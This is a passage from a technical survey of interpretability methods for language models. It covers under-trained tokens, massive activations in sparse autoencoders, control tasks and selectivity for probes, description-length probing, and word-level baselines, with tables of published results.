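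$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} E_i \qquad\qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

A small distance $d_i$ is suspicious.

Both indicators rank tokens but give no natural cutoff, so Land and Bartolo check the top 2% by prompting. They use three prompts that repeat the token many times and set the model up to produce it once more. The model gives a normal token a high probability here. If a token's probability stays below 1% in all three prompts, they count it as confirmed under-trained.

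The method worked well on OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in that data, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompting check on all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191, and about 92% of those ranked in the top 2% by the indicators.

Across models, the confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. This is probably an underestimate for some models, because the check cannot confirm more than 2%. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens failed, which suggests more exist beyond the cutoff. Land and Bartolo also left out tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. The count doesn't depend only on the vocabulary. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but the check confirmed 3,161 tokens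 in the smaller model and 800 in the larger.

### Broader tests and repairs

Other researchers use wider definitions and report much higher numbers. Li and colleagues asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed at any of these. They found 7,895 among 182,517 tokens, or about 4%. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used the same three tasks on entire vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 17.17% of tokens and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86%.

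By comparison, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because a model receives a common word as a single number and can use the word correctly but still miscount its letters. The higher figures are therefore poor estimates of how many tokens are under-trained.

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by replacing them with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, which is usually possible. Deleting the last merge of every glitch token fixed 37% of them in Llama and 41% in Qwen. However, it also broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens, respectively, because longer words depend on the same merges. In Qwen, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but without it the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens instead of one, and the model then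 fails the tests on that word.

Their own method, GlitchPatch, searches for the best replacement for each glitch token separately and leaves other tokens unchanged. Averaged over ten models, it fixed 85% of glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones. It also made identical text following a glitch token 3.8% more predictable, so a glitch token affects what the model computes at later positions as well as at its own.

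### Consequences for probes and latents

There is little direct evidence on how under-trained tokens affect interpretability. Land and Bartolo measured embeddings and outputs, and Tang and colleagues measured outputs, but neither group tested probes or SAEs. Some effects are still likely, given how these tools work.

A token embedding close to zero contributes almost nothing to a linear probe's score. However, a model's layers typically rescale their input to a standard size, so the first layer may amplify the small vector, including remnants of its random initial values. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space. Two tokens with almost the same embedding will produce almost the same activations in the same context, so they would be hard to tell apart with a probe or an SAE. An SAE will also have had few or no examples of these tokens in training, so there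 is little reason to trust the latents that fire on them.

Under-trained tokens should not change a probe's average accuracy much on ordinary text, where they are rare by definition. They matter more when researchers search a whole vocabulary, because a token that never occurs then counts as much as "the". Dooms and Wilhelm did this when they looked for the token closest to an activation, and a researcher might also rank all tokens by how strongly they activate a latent. If 0.1% to 1% of a 128,000-token vocabulary is under-trained, that is 128 to 1,280 tokens, enough to fill a list of the top 20. Land and Bartolo's indicators take little compute, so researchers can use them to filter such lists. Turning each token into text and tokenizing it again also helps, because it reveals tokens that text can never produce. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 of these, all of them emojis.

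Alternative tokenizations could also be used to test detectors. If a finance probe's output changes when the same sentence is tokenized differently, the probe depends on more than the sentence's meaning. The result would need to be interpreted carefully, because unusual splits can also disrupt the model's processing, as Tang and colleagues' broken normal tokens show.

### Very large activations at particular tokens

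Well-trained tokens can also distort results if the model produces enormous activations at them. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the first token of every text has an activation vector 10 to 100 times longer than those of other tokens. In Qwen3-8B, a second token in the same text sometimes has an enormous activation too, from the middle layers on. This second token is usually a digit in The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and the first content word after a short opening token in Wikipedia articles. Earlier research links these massive activations to attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

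A few such tokens can dominate reconstruction error. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for nearly all of the SAEs' error. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore excluded any token whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed less than 1% of tokens in each of their five models and, except in Qwen3-8B, changed the share explained by less than 0.03.

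Massive activations can also make an SAE look better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, where a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If that direction's share is $w$, the unexplained fraction $U$ splits into

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

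In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share outside the dominant direction, $1-w$, is about 0.11%. The SAE reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of everything else. Since 33% of 0.11% is about 0.04%, the reported score was 99.96% explained. Anything the model encodes about finance would mostly be in that 0.11%, which has little effect on the score.

These two findings seem to conflict, since the massive activations were the worst-reconstructed tokens in one study and the best-reconstructed direction in the other. The results probably differ because Cagnetta and Acevedo used the released Qwen-Scope SAEs, whose developers had removed extreme activations from the training data, while Delisle and Tan's SAEs were trained on data that included them.

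The choice of SAE also affects how reliably researchers can identify important latents. Suppose $v$ is the dominant direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Two latents with directions $v+u$ and $v-u$ add up to $2v$, so they reconstruct the dominant direction as well as one latent along $v$. An SAE that keeps the $k$ largest latents has no penalty on their size, so $u$ can be almost anything and varies with the random starting weights. Removing one of the two latents leaves $u$ uncancelled and disrupts the model, which makes that latent look important.

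This matches what Delisle and Tan observed when they ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from different starting weights, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. In SAEs with the older penalty on the latents' total size, at least 95% of the top 50 recurred, because the penalty favours a single latent along $v$. For existing SAEs, it was enough to exclude latents that overlap noticeably with the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

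The effect on detecting concepts seems to be much smaller. Delisle and Tan also trained probes on 20 latents at a time to classify texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

Massive activations could still reveal a text's token count to a probe that averages over positions. If the first token has a vector of length 100 and the text has $T$ tokens, that vector adds a component of length $100/T$ to the average, which is 5 for 20 tokens and 2.5 for 40. Delisle and Tan's classification tests also used averages but truncated texts to 64 tokens, which limits how much this cue could have helped.

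Dropping the first position is a common precaution, but it doesn't work for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% afterward, so researchers using that model need to exclude tokens based on the size of their activations instead.

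## Control tasks and selectivity

A control task gives each word a random but fixed label to measure how easily a probe could score well by memorising words and their tags. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the same activations, once with the real labels and once with the random ones. They used ELMo, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and other researchers have since adapted the method to transformers and SAEs.

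### How the random labels work

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign one of the 45 tags to each word type. They draw tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so the control task and the real task have a similar mix of labels. If "bank" is assigned "adverb", it is labeled an adverb in "the river bank", in "you can bank on it" and in every test sentence where it appears.

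A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising that word's label. "Bank" and "lender" have similar meanings and usually the same real tag, but their control tags are drawn independently, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Context doesn't help either, because the label doesn't depend on it.

This puts a ceiling on control accuracy, because the probe can only guess at words that were missing from its training text. If a fraction $s$ of the test tokens are words from the training text, and the probe guesses right on a fraction $c$ of the others, the best possible score is

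$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

With 95% familiar tokens and a 10% success rate on the rest, the ceiling is 95.5%.

Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of random label. The probe has to find each word's grammatical parent, such as "car" for "red" in "a red car", so the label is a position in the sentence. A random position fixed for each word type might not exist in a short sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

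Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with grammatical annotations. These are their part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Setting | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
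|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the MLP is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random ones. Its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising words. The linear probe also memorises a lot, probably because accuracy counts every occurrence, so a few hundred very common words make up much of the score.

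A linear probe with limited rank must compress each activation into a few numbers before it chooses a tag. With ten numbers, its accuracy falls by 0.2 points on real tags and 7.2 on random ones. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer has a similar effect (the paper gives the layer's size as 10 units in one place and 45 in another). Ten numbers can apparently capture the regularities of grammar but fewer of the arbitrary facts about single words.

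Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the MLPs on part-of-speech tagging. Training on fewer sentences worked better for this task. Weight decay also did, but only at certain strengths, and there was no obvious way to choose the strength in advance.

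Choosing a probe is harder for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. The one-hidden-layer MLP got 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Weight decay raised the MLP's selectivity to 6.2 but lowered its real accuracy to 90.5%. Dropout, which was ineffective for part-of-speech MLPs, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7. Hewitt and Liang think that a bilinear probe can't access some information about sentence structure. If so, a researcher who always picks the most selective probe will miss that information.

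Li and Subramani's "linear separability gap", the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's, has the same problem. They take a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. On dependency edges, moving from the bilinear probe to the MLP adds 3.3 points to accuracy on the real task and 10.6 to accuracy on the control task. The gap is therefore −7.3, even though the MLP may have found real structure that the simpler probe couldn't capture.

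### Comparing layers

Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe tags parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity is 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% and 65.2%, so the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower control accuracy.

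Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer than from the first, so a probe on the second layer has to rely more on other properties of the activation. The control scores support the claim that word identity is harder to read. It is less certain that the probe relies more on other properties, because an activation that no longer reveals the exact word may still reveal that the word belongs to a group that are nearly always nouns. The second layer also wasn't more selective in every case. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity was slightly higher on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

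The same ambiguity affects newer studies. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) used a part-of-speech control task to test seven language models in six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo. Selectivity started low, rose through the middle layers and dipped slightly at the end. Such a rise can mean that grammar becomes easier to decode, that individual words become harder to decode, or both. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on the part-of-speech task and on the control task, as well as the difference.

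### How a selective probe can still rely on words

Many researchers take high selectivity as evidence that an activation encodes the property itself. Barez and colleagues, for example, write that it indicates the probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target property. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a model represents four words with one number each, and ignores context completely:

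| Word | Activation | Usual tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 1 | noun | noun |
| loan | 2 | noun | verb |
| lend | 8 | verb | noun |
| pay | 9 | verb | verb |

A linear probe on a single number can only split the words at a cutoff. A cutoff of 5 gives every word its usual tag. If the words are equally common and each has its usual tag in 95% of its occurrences, the probe is 95% accurate. On the control tags, no cutoff gets more than three of the four words right, so accuracy is at most 75%. The probe therefore has a selectivity of 20 points, even though these activations encode only the word's identity.

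Real embeddings behave similarly on a larger scale. Language model training tends to place words with similar grammar near each other, so a linear probe can separate thousands of nouns from thousands of verbs with a few directions. Random tags are unrelated to these groups. A linear probe is only guaranteed to fit arbitrary labels for about as many words as the activation has dimensions, far fewer than a large corpus contains.

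High selectivity rules out the explanation that a powerful probe memorised the answer for each word, but the probe may still rely on which words appear. A probe that separates "loan", "mortgage" and "bank" from "tulip", "spade" and "compost" could have very high selectivity, because financial words cluster together and words that share a random label don't. It could still classify "bank" as financial whenever the word means the side of a river.

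Low selectivity is also easy to misread. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of sentence structure, dependency length and dependency depth. These properties depend more on context than on the word, while the random control labels depend only on the word. A linear probe can easily read the word, so memorising the control labels was the easier task. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the real information did become more accessible.

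In the same paper, the subtraction fails for tasks about short word sequences. The researchers put different sequences in the training and test sets, so the control probe couldn't have learned the test labels. Its $R^2$, which measures how much better its predictions are than always guessing the average, was negative, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

Some researchers use a weaker control that gives each example a random label, regardless of the words in it. This tests whether the probe can predict random labels on new examples better than chance, which should never happen. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe separated reasoning prompts from recall prompts with 99.75% accuracy, while one with random labels was 48.75% accurate, about chance. Prompt length alone predicted the real label with 64.75% accuracy, and it had been highly predictive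 in an earlier version of the dataset. The random-label probe would have scored about 50% however well length predicted the real label, so the researchers had to test length separately.

### The information-theoretic objection

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. In their view, probing should estimate how much an activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$. Information theory calls this quantity mutual information:

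$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a minimum for the information the activation contains about the label. Suppose "love" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, so its label has one bit of uncertainty. If a probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activation provides at least 0.8 bits. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, the minimum rises to 0.9, which is closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

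Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion follows from their definition, but the definition ignores how hard the information is to extract. Activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does, so by this standard the raw text would be as good a representation of grammar as any activation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a formal definition of ease of extraction is therefore needed. Restricting the probe, as Hewitt and Liang do, is a rough attempt at one.

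Pimentel and colleagues also replace the random labels with a comparison that bears more directly on lexical confounds. They use a function $c$ that reduces the activation to the word alone, and calculate the gain from context:

$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

For part-of-speech tags, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, they did so in all eleven, by at most 12%. The true gain can't be negative, so the other six part-of-speech results reflect imperfect probes. Even so, the results suggest that context adds little to part-of-speech tagging, a task researchers had been using to test contextual activations. A probe could have high selectivity on this task while relying almost entirely on word identity.

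*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, provided the control is random. A trained word embedding gives similar words similar vectors, so it isn't a random control. Comparing activations with it can therefore expose a reliance on words that random labels miss.

### Measuring the effort of learning

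*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) evaluates probes by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If sender and receiver share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.015 bits when $p = 0.99$. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total also has to include the extra bits the receiver needs to obtain it.

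One of their two methods, the online code, never sends the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without one, at $\log_2 45$ or about 5.5 bits each. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses the probe to encode the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

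$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the labels up to $t_i$. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe finds it early and most labels cost very little. Arbitrary labels stay expensive for longer, because the probe has to see each word before it can learn that word's label.

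The other method, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to describe the labels. Training minimises the total and prunes hidden units that save fewer bits on the labels than their weights take to describe. This produced a small probe for real tags and a large one for random tags, without anyone choosing the size.

Voita and Titov trained an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on Hewitt and Liang's data. Hewitt and Liang had found that this probe has low selectivity. The last two columns give the length of the online code in kilobits. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

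| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by only 5.6 points, but encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits as encoding the real ones. Code length was also much more stable than accuracy across ten probe sizes and depths, so the method avoids most of the tuning that selectivity requires.

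The code lengths also help explain the reversal between ELMo's layers. Real tags take fewer bits from layer 1 than from layer 2, which suggests that part of speech is easier to extract from layer 1. Random tags take many more bits from layer 2 than from layer 1, so layer 2 has higher selectivity because individual words are harder to recognise there.

However, using description length doesn't remove the main limitation. At layer 0, the probe sees only a context-free vector for each word, yet real tags still take far fewer bits to encode than random ones. Grammatical regularities among the words themselves can therefore produce a short code without any information from context.

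### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that complicates this claim. They gave a frozen GPT-2 a sentence, followed by the word to tag, and had it predict a label as its next token. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, rather than a separate classifier.

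Prompting was 94.28% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 74.48% accurate on the control task, which uses random tags, giving a selectivity of 19.80. By this measure it was the least selective of the three methods, since an MLP probe had a selectivity of 24.43 and a linear probe 40.81. But on a GPT-2 with random weights, prompting was only 7.66% accurate on the control task, while the MLP was still 45.71% accurate. The prefix couldn't learn the random tags without the trained model.

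This is probably because a probe has to recognise a word before it can look up the word's label, and the trained model makes recognition easy. Prompting may have an extra advantage because the word to be tagged appears again near the end of the prompt. Control accuracy therefore measures both how much a probe can memorise and how clearly the activations show which word is present. Comparing the selectivity of different probes on the same activations is reasonably fair, but differences in selectivity are harder to interpret across models, layers or ways of reading the model.

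### Part-of-speech controls for SAE latents

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) encoded Llama-3-8B's layer-30 activations with an SAE of 131,072 latents. They then trained linear probes on the latents to predict 17 parts of speech in an English corpus covering many genres. The probes were 88% accurate on the real tags and 54% accurate on a control task that gave every word type a random tag.

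They conclude from the 34-point difference that lexical identity plays a minor role, but another of their results undercuts this. A probe on the model's context-free embeddings was also 88% accurate, so knowing the word was enough to match the SAE probe. The SAE probe might still gain some answers from context and lose as many others because the SAE reconstructs the word imperfectly. The selectivity result can't show whether this happened. A probe on the raw layer-30 activations reached 92%, which suggests that they contain some useful context that the SAE probe didn't use.

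Latent counts also suggest a lexical contribution. Bondielli and colleagues counted the latents needed to cover 95% of the words in a category, where a word is covered if at least one of those latents fires on it. Categories with a few fixed word forms, such as determiners, tended to need fewer latents than nouns or verbs. The researchers note that one latent per word form could produce this pattern without any latent for the category as a whole.

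### Controls based on position

Word-type controls don't suit every task. Aduah and Meyer couldn't use one to classify whole news articles by topic, because the control assigns random labels to word types and an article isn't one. Names raised a similar difficulty, since one name can span several words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for character counts, argues that control tasks don't apply there because token identity alone gives a probe no basis for counting characters. That is true of words missing from the probe's training data, but the probe could memorise the counts of words it has seen as easily as any other label, because each word's spelling is fixed.

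Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the idea to a non-lexical confound. They had a model reason through a question in writing and saved its activation at every token of the reasoning. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes could predict these labels on held-out questions.

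Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far along an activation is. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. The first gives every position a fixed random label, just as Hewitt and Liang give one to every word type. The second keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. The scores are average AUROCs over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance:

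| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Real labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The first control has the same weakness as random labels for words. The real success rate tends to fall along the chain, and that trend may be easier for a probe to learn than an arbitrary label for each position. Even a probe that uses only position could therefore score better on the real task than on the control.

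Shuffling avoids this problem because every position keeps its real success rate. A probe that reads only position should do equally well on the real and shuffled labels, so its selectivity should be about zero. Selectivity averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and it was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that the probes use more than position, although Qwen's selectivity on the task of judging causes was only 0.042, and its probe was barely better than chance.

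The same design would work for words. A researcher could shuffle the real part-of-speech tags among the occurrences of each word, so that "bank" is still tagged as a noun 95% of the time, but at random occurrences. In the four-word example, the probe that reads only word identity would be 95% accurate on both the real and the shuffled tags, so its apparent selectivity of 20 points would fall to zero. This test would also be useful for Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes. The fortieth token may be a digit in one chain of reasoning and a comma in another, so shuffling by position does not rule out that a probe is reading token identity.

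## Baselines for probes that label single words

Unlike a control task, which gives the probe random labels, a baseline keeps the real labels but restricts the input, for example to the word without its sentence. The difference between the probe's score and the score of this word-only baseline estimates how much the rest of the sentence contributes.

### Each word's most frequent label

The simplest baseline is a lookup table. It stores the most frequent label of each word in the training text and assigns that label every time the word occurs. If $p(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ and $p(y \mid w)$ is how often the word has label $y$, the table's expected accuracy is

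$$\sum_w p(w)\,\max_y p(y \mid w)$$

If "bank" is a noun in 95% of its occurrences, a table that gives each word its most common label gets those right and the other 5% wrong. With enough training text, no predictor that uses only the word can do better on words in that text, so a probe that does must be using context. A probe with the same accuracy as the table might also be using context, if it corrects some of the table's mistakes and makes as many new ones. Scoring the less common uses separately would reveal this, because the table gets all of them wrong.

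A probe can outperform the table on unfamiliar words without using context. Suppose 95% of the test tokens are familiar words, which the table labels with 92% accuracy. It labels the rest "noun" and is right 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 89.4%. A probe that uses only the word's embedding might match the table on familiar words and label 88% of the unfamiliar ones correctly, because their embeddings are similar to those of known words. Its overall accuracy would be 91.8%, which is 2.4 points higher than the table's.

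### A probe on the embedding layer

Training the same kind of probe on the model's context-free embeddings avoids this problem. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) did this for BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions. Its probes label a word, a phrase or a pair of these using only the vectors at those positions. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. The last column shows what share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect 100 the full model closes.

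| Task | Embedding layer | Full BERT-base | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 | 72% |
| Type of named entity | 90.9 | 96.2 | 58% |
| Dependency label | 80.1 | 95.1 | 75% |
| Relation between two entities | 57.4 | 82.0 | 58% |
| Participants' properties, such as awareness | 81.7 | 83.8 | 11% |

Context adds 15.0 points for dependencies and 8.3 for parts of speech, where the baseline is higher. The full model removes about three-quarters of the baseline's error in both cases.

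A large gap between the probe and the embedding baseline shows that the probe uses more than the word's embedding provides, but the probe's advantage may not come from the rest of the sentence. If the tokenizer splits "cabbages", the embedding of the last piece represents only "ages", while the activation at that piece may represent the whole word. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the baseline the embeddings of all the pieces. A deeper layer could also transform the word's own embedding into a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Researchers could check for this by running each word through the model by itself and probing the same layer.

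A small gap between a probe and its baseline can result from too little training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict dependency labels from BERT's embedding layer and from its sixth layer. The embedding-layer probe did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth-layer probe did better only with more. They suggest that easily recognised words such as "the" help a probe on the embeddings learn the simplest relations quickly.

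A probe's accuracy also depends on the size of its input vectors. ELMo's embeddings scored below its first contextual layer at every training size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information but matches the contextual layer's size. The doubled embeddings outscored that layer until the training set exceeded about 2,000 examples. With all the data, the contextual layer was 85.7% accurate and the doubled embeddings 72.9%.

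In a more recent model, Llama-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues found that a part-of-speech probe was only four points more accurate at layer 30 than at the embedding layer. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common parts of speech equally, rose slightly more, from 0.78 to 0.84. For words split into several tokens, they used the activation at the first token, which can't reflect later ones, so the gap doesn't come from the model recombining split words.

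### A probe on neighbouring words

A probe could beat the embedding baseline by using a single neighbouring word. "Bank" is almost certainly a noun after "the" and usually a verb after "they", so a probe that uses the preceding word can tag it without any other information about the sentence.

Tenney and colleagues tested how much nearby words help, using a small convolutional network that reads the embeddings of a word and its neighbours. Averaged over their tasks, one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the performance gap between ELMo's embedding layer and the full model, and two on each side closed 79%. The remaining 21% doesn't necessarily come from long-range context, because the small network learned how neighbouring words combine only from the labelled examples, while ELMo had also learned from a large amount of unlabelled text.

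The dependency results give better evidence of long-range context. The neighbour baseline's score fell quickly as the two related words got further apart, but full ELMo's score was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words. Neighbours also explained less of ELMo's advantage on tasks that depend more on meaning, such as deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

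Kunz and Kuhlmann looked at whether activations contain the neighbouring words themselves. They trained probes with one hidden layer of 64 units to name the words around a position, choosing from 8,282 words. These were the best accuracies in any BERT layer, with the embedding layer for comparison:

| Word to identify | Embedding layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 6–12% | 62.3% (layer 3) |
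| Previous word | 6–12% | 51.2% (layer 2) |
| Two positions away | 6–12% | 24.2% (layer 6) |
| Three positions away | 6–12% | 14.7% (layer 5) |

They propose the "context-only hypothesis", that a probe succeeds using only the identities of nearby words. They argue that none of the usual comparisons can rule it out. Random labels and random word vectors only test memorisation, and an embedding baseline contains no information about neighbouring words. A network with random weights does mix in that information, but a probe may do better on the trained network only because the trained network preserves it better.

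The hypothesis could also explain why probes often find parts of speech in early layers and sentence structure in middle ones. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover in early layers, and words two or three positions away are easiest to recover in middle layers. Probes for each task may just be most accurate in the layers where the words that task depends on are easiest to recover.

This plausibly explains part-of-speech tagging, which rarely needs more than the adjacent words. It is a less plausible explanation for dependencies over eight tokens, since the exact words are already hard to recover at a distance of three. The experiment shows that neighbouring words are available to a probe, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on grammar uses them. In a left-to-right model such as Llama, the activation can't contain the actual next word, though it may contain a prediction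 of it.

### Words absent from the training data

Another approach is to test the probe only on words missing from its training data, whose labels it can't have memorised. This is difficult with full sentences, because any two large sets of sentences share their most frequent words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes a method that randomly splits the training sentences in half and trains the probe on only one half. "Seen" words occur only in the half used for training, and "unseen" words only in the other half.

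A word that occurs in $n$ sentences has roughly a $(1/2)^n$ chance of being unseen. For a word in 10 sentences, that is about 0.1%, so researchers can learn very little about common words from this method. But seen and unseen words are about equally rare, so comparing them is fair.

The study applied this to part-of-speech probes on a Czech-to-English translation model. These are the accuracies with the largest training set, about 30,000 sentences:

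| Input to the probe | Probe | Seen words (%) | Unseen words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free embeddings | linear | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Context-free embeddings | MLP | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Contextual activations | linear | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Contextual activations | MLP | 97.7 | 96.1 |

The linear probe on contextual activations does equally well on seen and unseen words, so there is no sign that it memorised labels. However, the MLP on context-free embeddings is 94.2% accurate on words it never saw in training, only 1.9 points below the MLP on contextual activations.

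Held-out words don't remove the lexical confound, because similar words have similar embeddings. If $e$ is the embedding of a training word and $e'$ that of a held-out word, the difference between their scores on a linear probe with weights $w$ is at most

$$|w \cdot e' - w \cdot e| \le \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert e' - e \rVert$$

Words with similar embeddings must get similar scores. A finance probe trained on "loan" and "mortgage" can therefore classify "lender" as a finance word even if it was absent from the training data, and may do so whatever the context. A large drop in performance on held-out words is good evidence of memorisation, but a small drop doesn't show that the probe uses context.

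Tokenizer variants can weaken the test further. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains probes on the output embeddings of Pythia-160M to predict categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Its main analysis splits the data by vocabulary entry, so "dog" with a leading space can be in the training set and "Dog" in the test set. The paper repeats the analysis with all forms of a word on the same side of the split, which removes these near-duplicates, although "dog" and "puppy" can still be on opposite sides.

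Researchers still test probes on held-out words. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses 50 word forms for each of four parts of speech, with three samples of each form, and no form occurs in both training and test data. Sampling every form equally also prevents a few very common words from dominating the score.

Withholding only a test word's own positions isn't enough when the probe reads contextual activations. If "lender" is a test word but still appears in the training sentences, a probe trained at the word before it may pick up "lender" anyway, because the next word can often be decoded from BERT's activations. The method with two halves avoids this by withholding whole sentences.

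### Conditional probing

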